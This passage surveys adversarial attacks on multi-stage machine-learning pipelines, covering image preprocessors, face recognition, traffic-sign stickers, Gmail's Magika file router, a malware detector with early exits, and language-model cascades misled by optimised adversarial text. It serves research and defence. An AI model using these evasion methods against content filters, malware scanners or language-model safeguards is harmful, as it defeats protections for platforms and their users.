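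This protects less against decision-based attacks, which begin with a picture that the whole filter already accepts. Every later acceptance shows that all the stages passed the picture. Near the boundary, rejections usually come from the stage closest to its threshold, and the attacker can follow that stage's boundary without knowing which stage it is.

An attacker can sometimes isolate a stage even when the system returns only a final label, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with preprocessors. Their attacker starts with two pictures that get different labels and uses about 40 queries of binary search to bring them together until they differ in a single pixel, by 1/255. The pair is then so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reaching the classifier would alter at least one label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor, such as resizing to 224 pixels, and changes both pictures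 in ways that this preprocessor would remove completely. If neither label changes over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

On models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying an arbitrary resizing step took 632 queries on average, a centre crop 52 and a JPEG compression setting 70. An attacker who tried only common resizing settings needed about 49. If there are two preprocessors, the attacker treats the second as part of the classifier, identifies the first, and then uses it to identify the second. With 601 possible sizes and 51 possible JPEG qualities, identifying them one at a time leaves 652 candidates to consider instead of 30,651 combinations. At the measured averages, identifying both would take roughly 700 queries.

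### Preprocessing as a stage

An attacker's change has to get through the preprocessor too, even though a preprocessor never rejects anything. For example, reducing a picture to 16 brightness levels rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17. If the attacker raises every value by 4, about three-quarters of them still round to the same level, and the change to those pixels disappears.

Developers once proposed such steps as defences. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried reducing pictures to 3 bits (eight levels) per value, JPEG compression, and random cropping followed by rescaling. Cropping leaves the attacker's change in the picture but moves it to positions it wasn't designed for. JPEG represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their amounts, with the heaviest rounding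 on the fine patterns. *Shield* (2018) found that even mild compression restored much of the accuracy lost to two attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because those changes consist mostly of fine patterns. Stronger compression generally restored more but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

These defences are much weaker against attackers who account for the preprocessor. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) attacked the resizing step and the classifier as one system, using only the system's final decisions. Most existing defences against image-scaling attacks were ineffective when the attack also targeted the classifier behind them.

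*Preprocessors Matter!*, published the same year by Sitawarin and colleagues, extended the approach to arbitrary preprocessors and is the main source on how preprocessors affect query attacks. Its target was a ResNet-18, a small standard network. Attacks that ignored the preprocessor wasted queries, and a larger query budget didn't make up for the loss. One of these attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries.

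For resizing, the remedy is to avoid the preprocessor during the search. The attacker shrinks the upload to the size the classifier uses and attacks the small version, which the resizing step leaves alone. Resizing is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix M. If x is the large upload, s its shrunken version and s′ the small adversarial picture, the smallest change to the upload that produces s′ gives

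x′ = x + M⁺(s′ − s),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the matrix that picks the smallest of the many possible solutions. For the simplest kind of resizing, this brings the average ℓ₂ change for HopSkipJump from 16.5 down to 3.7, almost the same as with no preprocessor. With bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, it only falls from 25.5 to 6.0, so a host that blends pixels makes the attacker change more.

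Compression and rounding need a different method because the attacker can't search a space where most small steps are impossible. The attacker instead runs each trial image through their own copy of the preprocessor before submitting it, and estimates the gradient from the changes that survive. The table gives the average ℓ₂ change HopSkipJump needed to reach any wrong class.

| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
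|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

With JPEG, the informed attacker needed less than half the change needed without any preprocessor. A likely reason is that rounding, which erases some small changes, can amplify well-placed ones. With 16 levels, a pixel value of 8 rounds to 0 and a value of 9 rounds to 17, so raising the pixel from 8 to 9 changes the classifier's input by 17.

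Chains of preprocessors were harder to attack than single ones. In targeted attacks with QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump, the average change needed was 19.1 with no preprocessor and 21.0 with JPEG alone. When the system resized a 1024-pixel picture to 256, cropped it to 224 and then compressed it, the informed attack needed 153.7 and the uninformed one 283.1. Sitawarin and colleagues' general conclusion, that informed attacks do as well as attacks on the model alone, doesn't hold for this three-step chain.

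A preprocessor can also harm the defender when there is no attacker. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated pictures on images after common processing. The detector GramNet recognised 93.54% of unprocessed fakes, 98.67% after blurring, and 0.48% after JPEG compression at quality 75. If a host compressed uploads this way before running GramNet, the detector would miss almost all fakes, and an attack tested only on the compressed pictures would seem to succeed nearly every time.

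### Face recognition with an unknown crop

Preprocessing can stop an attack from transferring even if the attacker has an exact copy of the classifier. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, studied people who alter photographs of themselves to avoid recognition. A recognition system first finds the face, crops the picture to it and resizes the crop. A second model converts the crop to a list of numbers, and the system reports a match if this list is similar enough to one on file.

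Croft and colleagues used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and gave the attacker and the target the same recognition model, ArcFace, so that the two differed only in preprocessing. They used three attacks to compare seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 or 12 out of 255. When both sides used the same detector, almost every altered photograph avoided a match. The table shows the results for one attack, LowKey.

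| Detector used to prepare the attack | Target uses MTCNN | Target uses RetinaFace | Target uses OpenCV | Target uses Dlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 66% | 96% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 100% | 64% | 95% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 23% | 100% |

The lowest rate in the comparison was 22%, a fall of 78 percentage points. The detectors MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8 crop faces similarly, and attacks prepared with one nearly always worked on the other two. Their failures are correlated, so adding RetinaFace as a second check after MTCNN would give almost no extra protection against this attack. However, in a separate analysis of one detector, overlap between crops accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened.

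Success rates for different targets are also hard to compare because Croft and colleagues set the matching threshold separately for each system. Photographs prepared with MTCNN had an average similarity to the original of 0.39 on the OpenCV system and 0.56 on the Dlib system, so the attack was stronger on OpenCV. But 96% avoided a match on Dlib, compared with 66% on OpenCV. The similarity scores show the effect of cropping more clearly, with an average of −0.58 when the target also used MTCNN.

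The resizing method made little difference, except that one attack barely worked when prepared with the crudest method. An attacker who does not know which detector the target uses, and is therefore unsure of the crop, can average the attack over randomly chosen preprocessing steps. Averaging over nine steps raised LowKey's success on the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%.

Most of these tests kept the crop fixed at the position of the face in the original photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the altered photographs, the crop moved slightly, overlapping the old one by about 94%. This raised the average similarity for LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30, even though attacker and target used the same detector. A change designed for the recognition model had disturbed the stage before it, and the figure of 300 tries depends on there being no such interference.

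### The same check, many times

A pipeline may also apply one stage repeatedly. Suppose the image host starts accepting video, runs its classifier on ten frames of each clip and rejects the clip if any frame is classified as banned. If the results for different frames are independent, an attack that evades the classifier on 90% of frames passes all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a change that works on one will often work on the next. If the attack always fails on either all ten frames or none, 90% of clips pass. If it fails on exactly one frame in every clip, no clips pass.

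Driver-assistance systems provide a real example. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs from a car's camera. They prepared the stickers on two surrogate models and drove four commercial car models past stop signs and speed-limit signs, three times for each of 30 combinations. Two combinations succeeded on all three drives and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

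Three of the four car models remembered the signs they had seen. After seeing a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only when the car passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into n distance ranges with success rates f₁, …, fₙ and estimating the overall success rate as

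(f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n), with m = d/(vt),

where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise a detection. The number m counts the car's chances to memorise the sign. The table applies this to white-box attacks on research models, averaged over several speeds and values of t.

| Distance from the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
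| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The estimates for the whole approach depend heavily on t. For RP₂, a car at 35 mph that needs one second to memorise a sign has about two chances, and the formula gives 20%. A car at 25 mph that needs half a second has more than five chances, and the formula gives about 1%. The formula also treats the chances as independent, although the camera sees the same sticker each time.

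Memory can't explain every failed attack on real cars. Of the two models that could read stop signs, the one without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks, while the one with it was the only car that any attack fooled. With so few cars, other differences between their systems could easily matter more than memory. The two successful attacks worked on every drive, as one would expect if a sticker that fools a system once tends to keep fooling it.

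The same memory makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because a single detection is enough. If a fake sign fools the detector in 10% of independent frames, the car will register it within ten frames 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated that, when transferred to research models, SIB's hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and its fake signs succeeded 64.2% of the time.

A system can require several detections before it acts, to avoid reacting to brief errors. The simulated driving tests in *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for object detectors, use a three-frame requirement for this reason. Such a rule makes evasion much easier. If the video filter rejected a clip only after detecting three banned frames in a row, the attack with 90% success per frame would pass ten independent frames 99.3% of the time instead of 35%. A host that adopts such a rule to reduce false alarms needs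 to measure evasion again.

### Trackers and moving cars

A tracker is a more flexible check over time. It predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches new detections to these predictions, so it can ignore detections that don't fit and bridge short gaps. This works well against accidental errors. *PapMOT* (2025), a study of attacks on trackers, found that a target partly covered by a plain white, plain black or photographic patch kept the same identity throughout the video.

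An attacker can create errors that are too persistent or too numerous for the tracker. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested four trackers behind two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, in a driving simulator. They had white-box access and attacked only the detector, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255 to make it report many small false objects. They updated the changes at every frame for 300 frames on each of seven maps. HOTA, a score that combines detection accuracy with the accuracy of matching objects over time, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3 and to 25–27% with YOLOv4.

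Another measure, MOTA, is 100% minus the number of errors per real object. In the worst case it fell to −772.6%, or nearly nine errors per real object. In the first few frames, false objects were rare and tracking was largely unaffected, so the trackers tolerated a few errors but not a steady stream. A simpler stage that filters objects by type may be more useful here. Wu and colleagues also tested applying the same change to every frame, and most of the false objects it created were birds or chairs. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would often discard them.

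An attacker who wants to cause a crash may not need to attack every camera frame. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two simulated driving systems that turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacker couldn't query the systems. Transfuser, one of the two, had a perfect driving score of 100 on the undisturbed route. Blurring every frame reduced this to 0.13, and blurring every eleventh frame, or about two of the 20 processed each second, reduced it to 36.

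These scores are less precise than they look because a few events determine them. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so two such collisions reduce it from 100 to 36. All the tests used one 1,130-metre route, and some results were erratic. In an attack that added ghost objects to the images, disturbing every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1.1, while disturbing every frame, with the same limit on how much the images could change, reduced it only to 23.4. The tests show that occasional disturbances can cause a failure, but they don't establish how the risk depends on frequency.

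Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that compares successive frames and the overlapping views of three cameras. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, including the ghost-object attacks, which a method that looked for unusual images had missed. The test used the same three kinds of attack as the training data, and the attacker did not try to keep the frames or camera views consistent.

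## Pipelines in which one stage decides what happens next

When every stage must accept an input, a weak stage does limited harm, because the stronger stages still examine whatever it lets through. But when a stage determines which stage comes next or can end the process early, a mistake by a lightweight stage can keep the strongest detector from examining the input.

### What a wrong turn is worth

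Suppose an attacker alters banned photographs so that the image host's router takes them for drawings and sends them to the drawing classifier. Let m be the share of photographs for which this works. Let e_w be the share of misrouted photographs that the drawing classifier accepts, and e_r the share of correctly routed ones that the photograph classifier accepts. The share that gets through the filter is

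m · e_w + (1 − m) · e_r.

If m is 90%, e_w is 80% and e_r is 5%, then 72.5% of the banned photographs get through. If the drawing classifier accepts only 30% of the banned photographs it receives, the figure drops to 27.5%. The attack misroutes 90% of the photographs in both cases, so working out the evasion rate also requires measuring how often the scanner at the wrong destination accepts them.

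When a system can exit early, an attacker can succeed by making the small first model confident in a wrong answer, without sending the input to the wrong stage. Ordinary image damage can have the same effect. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, study the usual exit rule for a *cascade*, a series of models ordered from least to most computation. The system returns the small model's answer if its highest class probability is at least τ, and otherwise runs the large model. They built a cascade from a small network and a ResNet-18, with τ at 0.7, and tested it on small images in ten classes. Under mild noise, the large network classified 84% of images correctly and the small one 67%, but the small network's confidence had become a poor guide to its errors. The cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the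 large network could have recovered. As the images gradually degraded from frame to frame, the share passed to the large network fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The answers also changed less often between frames, so an operator monitoring only their stability would have thought the system was coping well.

On a harder task with 100 classes, severe noise pushed both networks below 10% accuracy. Passing more pictures on would have achieved nothing there.

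### Gmail's file-type router

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes the best-documented attack on a real router, which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues carried out on Gmail's malware filter. Most of the team worked at Google, and Gmail gave permission in advance. The filter first scans an attachment for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, one or more routers identify the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type examines the file. The filter uses routers because running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

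One of the routers is Magika, a small neural network that Google uses for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Google says it processes hundreds of billions of files a week. According to Google figures quoted by Nasr and colleagues, Magika improved file identification by 12% over the earlier rule-based tools and allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. The router therefore made the filter better at catching ordinary malware, but also gave attackers a new component to attack.

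Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. In a three-megabyte file this is about 0.05% of the content, and the rest has no effect on the output. Google had published the same weights that Gmail was using, so anyone could download them and get white-box access to this one stage, even though the scanners behind it were secret.

Nasr and colleagues first measured how easily the model alone could be misled, without checking whether the changed files still worked. They took 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. They used gradients to find the most influential bytes, tried replacement values and kept the best. Changing fewer than three bytes misled the model on over half the files, and changing five misled it on 90%.

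They then allowed only changes that kept the file valid in its own format, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough to misroute 90% of files, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file. Office documents needed the most changes. The increase from five bytes to 13 isn't due only to keeping files valid, because the two tests used different mixes of file types.

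Nasr and colleagues use these byte counts mainly to compare defences, because changing a thousand bytes of a program may be no harder for the attacker than changing ten.

### One file through the whole filter

The 90% figure is the rate of misrouting. Nasr and colleagues report a proof of concept against the complete filter, using a single malicious PDF. They picked one that popular antivirus products didn't recognise, so that the signature scan wouldn't stop it, and altered it to mislead Magika. They also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, in ways that might make some recipients less likely to open the file. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

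One delivered file shows that the whole filter could fail, but not how often. In the formula above, the study measures m for Magika but not e_w, and a scanner for the wrong file type may still reject some malware. Nobody tested whether 90% of altered malware would have reached an inbox, though the paper's abstract can give that impression by putting the 13 bytes, the 90% and the delivery of malware over Gmail into one sentence.

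### Hiding the real router

Gmail could remedy this by no longer using the published weights. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker would still know Magika's design and training code and could collect similar training data. They gathered 20 million files for their own surrogates.

The first test used a private model, made by retraining the same design from a different random starting point and keeping the new weights hidden. With one surrogate, changing ten bytes misled the private model 35% of the time. An attacker with full access succeeded 90% of the time and needed to change only five bytes. With a large enough ensemble of surrogates, the attack was nearly as effective as a direct attack on the private model.

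Attacks using a single surrogate were even less successful when the private model had a different architecture. Varying the depth and width of the surrogates recovered some of that lost success.

The third idea was to shift the positions of the 1,536 bytes by up to a few hundred bytes and keep the shift secret. This stopped many attacks prepared on a single surrogate, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions again exceeded 90%. The attacker reduced the computation needed by sending probe files to the target and using its classifications to narrow down the likely positions, much as Sitawarin and colleagues had done with image preprocessors.

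Adversarial training, one of two further defences that changed the training, worked only while the attacker changed no more bytes than the training had covered. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten changed bytes, enough to misidentify many more attachments at Gmail's volume, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

The other approach, *similarity unpairing*, alters the public model instead of the private one. Google would fine-tune the version it publishes to minimise

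L = L_xe + λ · C_s,

where L_xe is the ordinary classification loss, C_s is the cosine between the two models' gradients, and λ sets how much the cosine counts. The public model stays accurate, but its gradients become a poor guide to those of the private model. This reduced transfer from the public model alone. Attackers who knew about the method could train several unpaired surrogates of their own, and the number of bytes they needed dropped sharply again.

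### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that Google deployed still uses secret preprocessing but makes the secret much harder to guess. The system divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. The private model takes scrambled bytes as input in both training and use.

A classifier that reads scrambled files can still recognise file types because identical blocks always scramble to the same result. If every PDF of a given version starts with the same 16 bytes, the scrambled versions also share an opening pattern. An attacker without the key can't work out what a changed byte will look like after scrambling, so a surrogate's gradients are of little help.

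Full AES encryption uses at least ten rounds. In a standard round, a change to one byte spreads to four bytes of its block, and a second round spreads it to all 16. Extra rounds would hide more from the attacker, but they would also turn similar files into seemingly unrelated inputs for the model. Accuracy fell substantially as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. Chaining the blocks, so that each affects the next, also reduced accuracy. A single round kept the model useful and added less than a microsecond per file.

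To test this version, they trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that misled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The result differs from the one for secret byte positions because there are far more possible keys. A few thousand surrogates can cover shifts of a few hundred bytes quite well, while an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values.

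Some of the remaining successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also makes the protected model misidentify files. Nasr and colleagues note that attacking the target directly works better than transfer, and that an attacker with the key would succeed. The key stops attackers from using the published model as a copy of the production router, but it does not make the router robust. It was still worth adding for Gmail, since the published model was the easiest way to attack the router.

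These results apply to Magika as it was when tested. Production no longer uses the public weights, and Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the public version released that November recognises more than 200 file types, up from about 100.

### A malware detector with adjustable exits

Gmail's scanners are secret, so an outsider can't find out how much protection each stage adds. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector of their own, OBELISK, to make that measurement possible. It has three levels:

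- *Signatures.* 236 byte patterns identify known malware, and a list of 2,648 known Windows files identifies harmless programs.
- *Static analysis.* A model built from decision trees computes the probability p that a program is malicious, without running it.
- *Dynamic analysis.* An emulator runs the program, and a neural network classifies the record of its behaviour.

A threshold δ determines which programs go to the emulator for dynamic analysis. The system accepts a program immediately if p is at most δ, rejects it if p is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise sends it to the emulator. With δ at 0.037, the widest setting tested, the system accepts a program with a p of 0.03, rejects one with 0.98, and sends one with 0.5 to the emulator.

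The standard version never accepts a program early based on p. Except for known Windows files, every program that the static model doesn't reject goes to the emulator, so malware that the signatures miss has to evade both models. Ponte and colleagues compared the standard version with three filtered versions, each at 12 values of δ, and set all 37 systems to flag about 1% of harmless programs.

| Version | Early acceptance by static model | Training data | Training time | Average time per program | Robustness |
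|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | everything | at least 100 hours | at least 4 seconds | highest overall |
| OBV1 | yes | everything | at least 100 hours | mostly about a tenth as long | close to standard at medium δ |
| OBV2 | yes | static model trained only on programs the signatures leave open | at least 100 hours | mostly about a tenth as long | next to standard, with OBV1, at medium δ |
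| OBV3 | yes | both models trained only on programs earlier levels leave open | shortest | mostly about a tenth as long | lowest |

On ordinary malware, filtering appears to save a lot of time while missing little. OBV3 at the widest setting detected about 96% of malware, although its dynamic model was trained on only 3,373 behaviour records instead of 67,611. Most of the saving comes from skipping the emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds per program, compared with 0.26 seconds to extract the static features. The standard version's four-second average is low because about half the test programs were malware, much of which never reached the emulator. On a service where nearly every file is harmless, the average would be closer to eight seconds.

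Detection of ordinary malware got worse when δ was small and more programs went to the emulator. This is because the dynamic model is less accurate than the static one, even though its stage is the slowest in the pipeline and uses the most resources.

### Which level stops the attacks

Ponte and colleagues then attacked the systems with altered versions of 700 malware programs. Every alteration added content without changing what the program does. They counted a program as evading the system if any available alteration worked. They also varied what the attacker knew: nothing, the signatures, the static model, or both.

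In the standard version, the signature level, the simplest in the system, stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. Some attacks borrow content from harmless programs, and some of that content happens to match a malware signature. An attacker who has the list of signatures can avoid those matches. Some products store their signatures on the user's own computer, where an attacker can extract them.

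A larger threshold δ lets the attacker finish by pushing p down to a less extreme value, but it also makes the system reject more programs early. OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust in the middle of the range, with δ at about 0.003 to 0.005. Smaller settings probably did worse because they leave more decisions to the weak dynamic model. At the widest setting of OBV3, an attacker could defeat the whole system by evading the static level alone. The dynamic model, trained on 3,373 records, stopped almost none of the programs that did reach it.

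Ponte and colleagues recommend OBV3 with δ at about 0.003 as a compromise when no single constraint dominates. Its detection rate under attack was on average less than 10% below the standard version's. They recommend the standard version if robustness matters most and users can wait several seconds.

These robustness figures are upper limits, because an attacker with more time or better tools could do at least as well. The attacks were prepared against signatures and static models, then transferred to the full system. None searched by querying the full system, because the emulator slows each query to about eight seconds. At that rate, a run of 500 queries takes more than an hour, and doing one run after another for all 700 programs would take about a month. The attacks were also not designed to mislead the dynamic model, and Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for doing so.

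### Failed attacks still cost time

An attack can slow OBELISK down even when the system eventually catches it. The added content makes files larger, so static analysis takes longer, and programs that get past the first two levels without being accepted go to the emulator.

If a filtered system sends 5% of ordinary files to the emulator, the average time is 0.26 + 0.05 × 8.1, or about 0.67 seconds. A file altered so that its p falls between the two thresholds takes about 8.4 seconds, over 12 times as long. If one file in ten is altered this way, the average for all files more than doubles, to about 1.4 seconds. Such files slow the standard version less, because it already sends most harmless files to the emulator.

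Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether someone could deliberately use this to overload the emulator. Such a test already exists for cascades of language models.

### Weak language models in front of strong ones

Companies use cascades of language models to save money. A cheap model answers the user's question, and a *decision module*, usually another small language model, judges whether the answer is good enough to return. If not, the system asks a stronger model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tests whether the cheap parts make such a system easier to attack than the strong model alone.

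For two models, their analysis comes down to a short formula. Let q be the share of inputs on which the cascade stops at the weak model, and let w and s be the error rates of the weak and the strong model on those particular inputs. On all other inputs, the cascade returns the strong model's answer, so there is no difference. Therefore

error of the cascade − error of the strong model = q · (w − s).

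The cascade is worse than the strong model exactly when the weak model makes more errors on the inputs it keeps than the strong model would. Sun and colleagues call this a mild assumption and conclude that cascades are inherently worse, even without an attacker. But a cascade can be more accurate than its best model if the decision module keeps inputs on which the weak model makes fewer errors. In their own results, in the first row of the table below, the cascade was right 78% of the time before the attack and the strong model 76%, so w must have been smaller than s.

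Sun and colleagues attacked that selection by adding text to each input. They optimised the text to make the weak model answer wrongly and the decision module approve the wrong answer. In some tests, they prepared the text on one cascade and used it unchanged on another.

| Test | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of the strong model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the cascade's models | 78% → 21% | 76% → 63% |
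| Text transferred to another open-model cascade | 82% → 37% | 84% → 69% |
| Text transferred to a third open-model cascade | 84.5% → 45.5% | 85% → 51% |
| Text transferred to models behind paid interfaces | 93.5% → 76% | 94.5% → 87% |

In the first test, the cascade performed 42 percentage points worse than the strong model. Since w − s can't exceed 1, at least 42% of the inputs must have stopped at the weak model. The attack cut the decision module's accuracy from about 86.5% to 18%, far worse than guessing. In the third test, though, the strong model did almost as badly as the cascade, so the weak stage accounts for only 5.5 points of the remaining gap.

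This comparison somewhat favours the strong model, because Sun and colleagues designed the text to mislead the small models. An attacker with full access to the strong model could target it directly and would probably bring its accuracy below 63%. The test is most relevant when attackers can obtain the small models, or closely related ones, but not the strong model. In tests of harmful requests, Sun and colleagues did also attack a strong model used alone, and they report much higher success against the cascade.

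The same method can also increase token cost by as much as 148.9% and running time by as much as 108.9%. But an attacker can't easily maximize both errors and cost, because sending more inputs to the strong model also gives it more chances to correct wrong answers. In news headline classification, the version that stopped wrong answers from being passed to the strong model reduced accuracy from 78% to 23% and made the cascade cheaper to run. The version that passed everything on raised the cost by about two-thirds and left accuracy at 63%.

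Three filters that look for unnatural text brought accuracy on the headlines back up from 23% to between 41.5% and 50%. At its strictest setting, one filter, based on average characters per token, stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of harmless inputs. Sun and colleagues advise against very lightweight decision modules and recommend monitoring how often the cascade passes inputs on. Such monitoring would catch a flood of attacks more easily than a single attack, which hardly changes that rate.

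### Proofs that don't survive the cascade

The problem also arises with strong stages. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that can provide a certificate with their answer, a proof that no input change of size up to ε would alter that answer. A cascade of them returns the first certified answer, and developers had treated its certificate as valid for the whole cascade.

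A small change to the input can alter the output of a cascade that returns the first certified answer, even when every certificate is correct. Suppose classifier A labels a banned picture "harmless" without a certificate, and classifier B labels it "banned" with one. The cascade returns B's answer. If the attacker changes the picture slightly so that A can certify "harmless", the cascade returns A's answer and the banned picture passes. Both certificates are correct because neither classifier changed its label. The change only affected which classifier's answer the cascade returned.

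Mangal and colleagues turned this into a white-box attack on published cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. In the worst case, a cascade that gave certified correct answers on 97% of the test images was right on only 11% under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single classifier was certified to be. Mangal and colleagues also proved that a form of weighted voting keeps the guarantee, because every classifier contributes to every decision and the attacker can't choose which one decides.

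A stage that uses little compute does not necessarily make a system weaker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard for language models in which a probe, a very small classifier that works from the model's internal activity, runs continuously and calls a classifier that uses more compute when the probe's score warrants it. This system used less compute and was more robust than both an earlier two-stage design and a single classifier that examined the whole exchange. The probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, so the probe probably caught some attacks that the others missed.

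## Combining prior knowledge with a few queries

When a transfer attack fails, the attacker still has the surrogate and one response from the target. The surrogate gives a better guess about what to try next than random noise, and the target's responses can correct that guess. Attackers combine the surrogate with queries in four main ways: they start a query-based search from a transferred image, use the surrogate's gradients to choose search directions, use queries to train the surrogate, or use queries to reweight an ensemble of surrogates.

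### A better starting point

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, prepared pictures on local models and used them as starting points for a query search. Against the image host's filter, such an attack ends after one query if the prepared picture passes. If the host rejects it but returns a score, the search might start from 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the host returns only decisions, the attacker needs a picture that already passes, so they enlarge the prepared change until the filter accepts it and then run a binary search back toward the original picture. In the earlier example, random noise led to a boundary at a distance of 13.7, while a surrogate's direction might reach one at 6.

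A misleading surrogate does limited harm here because testing the prepared image takes only one query, and every later step depends on the target's outputs. The main risk is that a greedy search settles near a bad starting point and never finds a better one.

Suya and colleagues also had the attacker focus on the most promising pictures, and they report that such a batch attack needs only a handful of queries. This holds for an attacker who has many pictures and doesn't mind which get through. If 20 of 100 pictures pass on the first query and the other 80 would each take 500, submitting every picture once yields 20 successes at an average of five queries each. An attacker who needs to get one particular picture through would need about 400 queries on average.

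### Surrogate gradients as directions

In a space of 150,528 pixel values, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one the attacker needs. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, therefore add the surrogate's gradient to the random directions that Sign-OPT tests with one query each. Sign-OPT searches for directions with a shorter distance to the decision boundary, so the attacker first finds the surrogate's boundary by binary search and computes the gradient there, without querying the target.

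Ma and colleagues also work out how much this should help. With q random directions at right angles to one another in d dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately √(2q/(πd)). If one of the q directions is a surrogate's gradient, and its own cosine with the true gradient is α, the expected cosine becomes approximately

[ |α| + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · √(2/(πd)) ] / √q.

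The table applies this to 100 directions and a 224×224 colour image. The last column shows roughly what the attacker could achieve with the same directions if they knew the best weight for each one.

| Surrogate's cosine α | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.301 |

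A useless surrogate does little harm, because it takes up only one test in 100. A surrogate that points the wrong way still helps, because the attacker learns this from the test and reverses the direction. But giving the surrogate's gradient the same weight as each random direction makes poor use of a good surrogate. With α at 0.3, the attacker would do six times better by following the surrogate's gradient alone.

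The attacker doesn't know α, so relying on the surrogate without checking it is risky. Ma and colleagues' second algorithm, Prior-OPT, uses slightly more queries per round to measure how well each surrogate matches the target, and weights it accordingly. They report that their approach needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They criticise several earlier attacks, including CISA, for setting the surrogate's weight by experiment instead of calculating it. However, Zheng and colleagues ranked CISA first among decision-based attacks in their 2023 comparison, so a weight set by experiment can work well with suitable surrogates.

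A gradient describes the surrogate at only one point. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's whole loss function instead. Bayesian optimisation estimates the target's loss for every possible change to the input, tracks the uncertainty of each estimate, and queries the change that looks most promising given both. The estimate normally starts at zero everywhere, but in this method it starts at the surrogate's loss f′, so the queries only have to reveal where the target's loss f differs.

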